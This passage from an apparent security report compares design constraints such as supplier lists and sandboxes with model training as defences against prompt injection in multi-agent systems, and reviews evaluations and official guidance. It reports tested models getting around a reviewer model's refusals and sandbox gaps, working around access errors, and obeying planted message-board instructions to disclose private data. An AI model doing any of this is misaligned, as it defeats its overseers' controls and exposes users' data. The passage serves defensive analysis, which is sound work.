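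An attack success rate of 0 percent can mean different things for design-level constraints and model-level defences. SEAgent's 0 percent on AgentDojo came from software that blocks forbidden paths, so further attempts along the same paths would also fail. The 0 percent for Opus 4.6 in coding came from 200 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

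The two approaches also miss different attacks. A supplier list stops a payment to a false account even when the invoice looks perfect. Training a model to resist stray instructions would not stop that payment. But the list does not prevent planted text from making the payments agent pay a real supplier too early. A well-trained model might notice that the request is odd. Without such a model, someone would have to write a rule about payment dates.

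Design constraints tend to block more legitimate work than model-level defences do. FORGE lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed by about 21 percentage points, although DelegateGuard blocked no legitimate action in its own, easier test. OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red did not hurt its model's general performance. A fixed rule has to refuse any request its designer did not foresee, even a legitimate one that a trained model could assess on its merits.

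Training can also make constraints more effective, because no constraint is perfectly configured. OpenAI's coding agent has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can refuse commands that would run outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. It exploited gaps in a badly configured setup in 0.3 percent of runs, while Astra never tried to get around a refusal. When the obstacle was an access error or a warning in the workplace software, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. These tests did not involve an attacker, but a hijacked agent could use the same gaps.

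### Whether better models make constraints unnecessary

The argument against constraints is strongest for the newest models. Injection attacks rarely succeed against them. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of harmful browser tasks in any of Hagag and colleagues' designs, and the Claude 5.5 models never interfered with a colleague's work in Kanchi's simulations. In the aiAuthZ test, the payment gateway blocked some legitimate work, and the attack would have failed even without the gateway. As models improve, a constraint prevents fewer attacks but still blocks as much legitimate work.

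OpenAI's newer tests extend this argument to messages between agents. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in these tests may still violate restrictions elsewhere.

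The usual reply is that a low attack success rate does not guarantee a limit on the number of successful attacks. If strangers send the invoice system 1,000 malicious emails a year and 0.21 percent succeed, as with GPT-Red's attacks on Astra, the company should expect about two successful attacks a year. If the mail agent ran on GPT-6 Sol, it should expect about 29. The real numbers could be much lower or higher because, as TechRepublic rightly notes, such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach.

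Whether a constraint is worthwhile then depends on how much a successful attack would cost. If each of the two attacks steals $20,000, the expected loss is about $42,000 a year. Suppose a supplier list would stop these thefts but delay 200 legitimate payments to new recipients, at a cost of $10 each in staff time. The list would cost $2,000, so it is clearly worth having, even with a model ten times harder to fool, which would reduce the expected loss to $4,200. But if a successful attack only mislabelled some emails and cost $50 to fix, the company would lose about $105 a year and could reasonably do without the constraint.

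A model's resistance to attack can also fall after an update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that jailbreak resistance had fallen in its November models, which led the company to adjust how the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are not the same as injections, but the episode shows that a company can't assume an updated model will be at least as resistant as the one it replaces. A design constraint such as a supplier list works the same way after the update.

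A design constraint limits only the actions its rules cover, and it fails without warning if the rules contain a mistake or there is a route around the monitor. In practice, developers use both design constraints and model-level defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still combines model alignment with sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### What existing evaluations leave untested

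Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Their findings weaken many claims about both design-level and model-level defences, especially claims about how agents are arranged. Forty-two of the works tested an attack or failure, and only 16 of those also tested a defence.

Of the 21 works on failures that could also happen in a single agent, only six tested a single agent for comparison. The other 15 can't show whether dividing the work among several agents made the system more or less secure. For example, a paper might report that a communication limit cut the attack success rate from 40 to 20 percent. If the rate for a single agent with the same tools was only 10 percent, it would have been safer not to divide the work.

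Thirty-six works studied failures that cannot occur with a single agent, such as collusion. Only 12 of these works varied the relation between agents, for instance by removing a link. The rest are weak evidence that a particular link, role or voting rule caused the failure, and therefore that restricting it would help.

Of the 44 works, 42 fixed membership in advance, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. They therefore don't cover some situations that delegation limits are meant for, such as a helper that outlives its parent or a bank's agent that joins halfway through a task. Guarantees that depend on the number of agents can also fail when new agents can join. For example, the classical guarantee for voting among seven agents covers up to two malicious ones. An attacker who can start four more agents voids it without compromising any existing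 member, because four of the eleven agents are then malicious and the guarantee requires fewer than a third. Claims about constraints therefore hold best for closed systems like the invoice example, where the company decides which agents exist.

The audit also found that most works can't be used to trace how an attack spread. Twenty works recorded complete runs, but only one of them reported which events depended on which. When several constraints operate together, a complete log may show that the attack failed but not which constraint stopped it.

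Yang and colleagues suggest that every claim about a defence should specify five things, which for the invoice system's supplier list might look like this:

- The target is any payment to an account that is not on the list.
- The defence observes each transfer request, but not the emails or messages that led to it.
- It intervenes before the transfer runs.
- It trusts the payment gateway and whoever edits the list.
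- It offers no recovery once money has left the account.

The list doesn't protect the inbox or stop planted text from reaching other agents. Yang and colleagues make the general point that blocking one step of an attack does not close every other route to the same harm.

### Official and industry recommendations

Official guidance mostly favours limits outside the model. NIST advises designers to assume that an attacker may control what a model writes, and US government security standards describe the reference monitor that should check the model's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn of a procurement agent that had broad access and whose permissions nobody reviewed after deployment. The Frontier Model Forum recommends deterministic controls that text in the agent's context can't override, and advises against relying on detection alone. The Forum also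 supports training and detectors, because strict limits alone may make agents less useful.

The experimental support for these recommendations varies:

| Recommendation | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Limit each agent's tools and actions | Strong for the actions removed, but weak against attacks that use tools the task needs |
| Don't let one agent combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication | Good in single-agent tests, where Muruaga's similar rules stopped every attempt to send data out |
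| Track where data came from, as CaMeL does | Good on benchmarks, but the attacks rarely targeted the gap between agents |
| Grant permissions for one task and then revoke them | Promising in small tests of AgenTRIM and PAuth |
| Add detectors or judging models | Good against fixed attacks in Ge's test, but uncertain against attackers who adapt |
| Ask a person before high-stakes actions | Evidence that some agents cause less harm when told to ask, but little on whether people then decide well |

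Practitioners call the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", and the Forum describes a proposal to keep any given agent from having all three. In a multi-agent system, a company would have to apply this rule to every group of agents that can pass information to one another. The invoice system could follow the rule for each agent and still be unsafe. Its mail agent reads private messages and strangers' emails but can't send anything, while its payments agent can contact the bank but can't read the inbox. Together they have all three, because the orchestrator connects them.

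Human approval is the recommendation most likely to become less effective as systems grow. The Forum notes that agents working in parallel produce too much for a person to review item by item, and that users who approve requests without reading them carefully may provide only an illusion of oversight. OpenAI's confirmation policy made several models safer, but its results don't measure how carefully an employee would read a request after reviewing dozens that day. A company could test this by adding a few false invoices to the approval queue and counting how many its staff approve.
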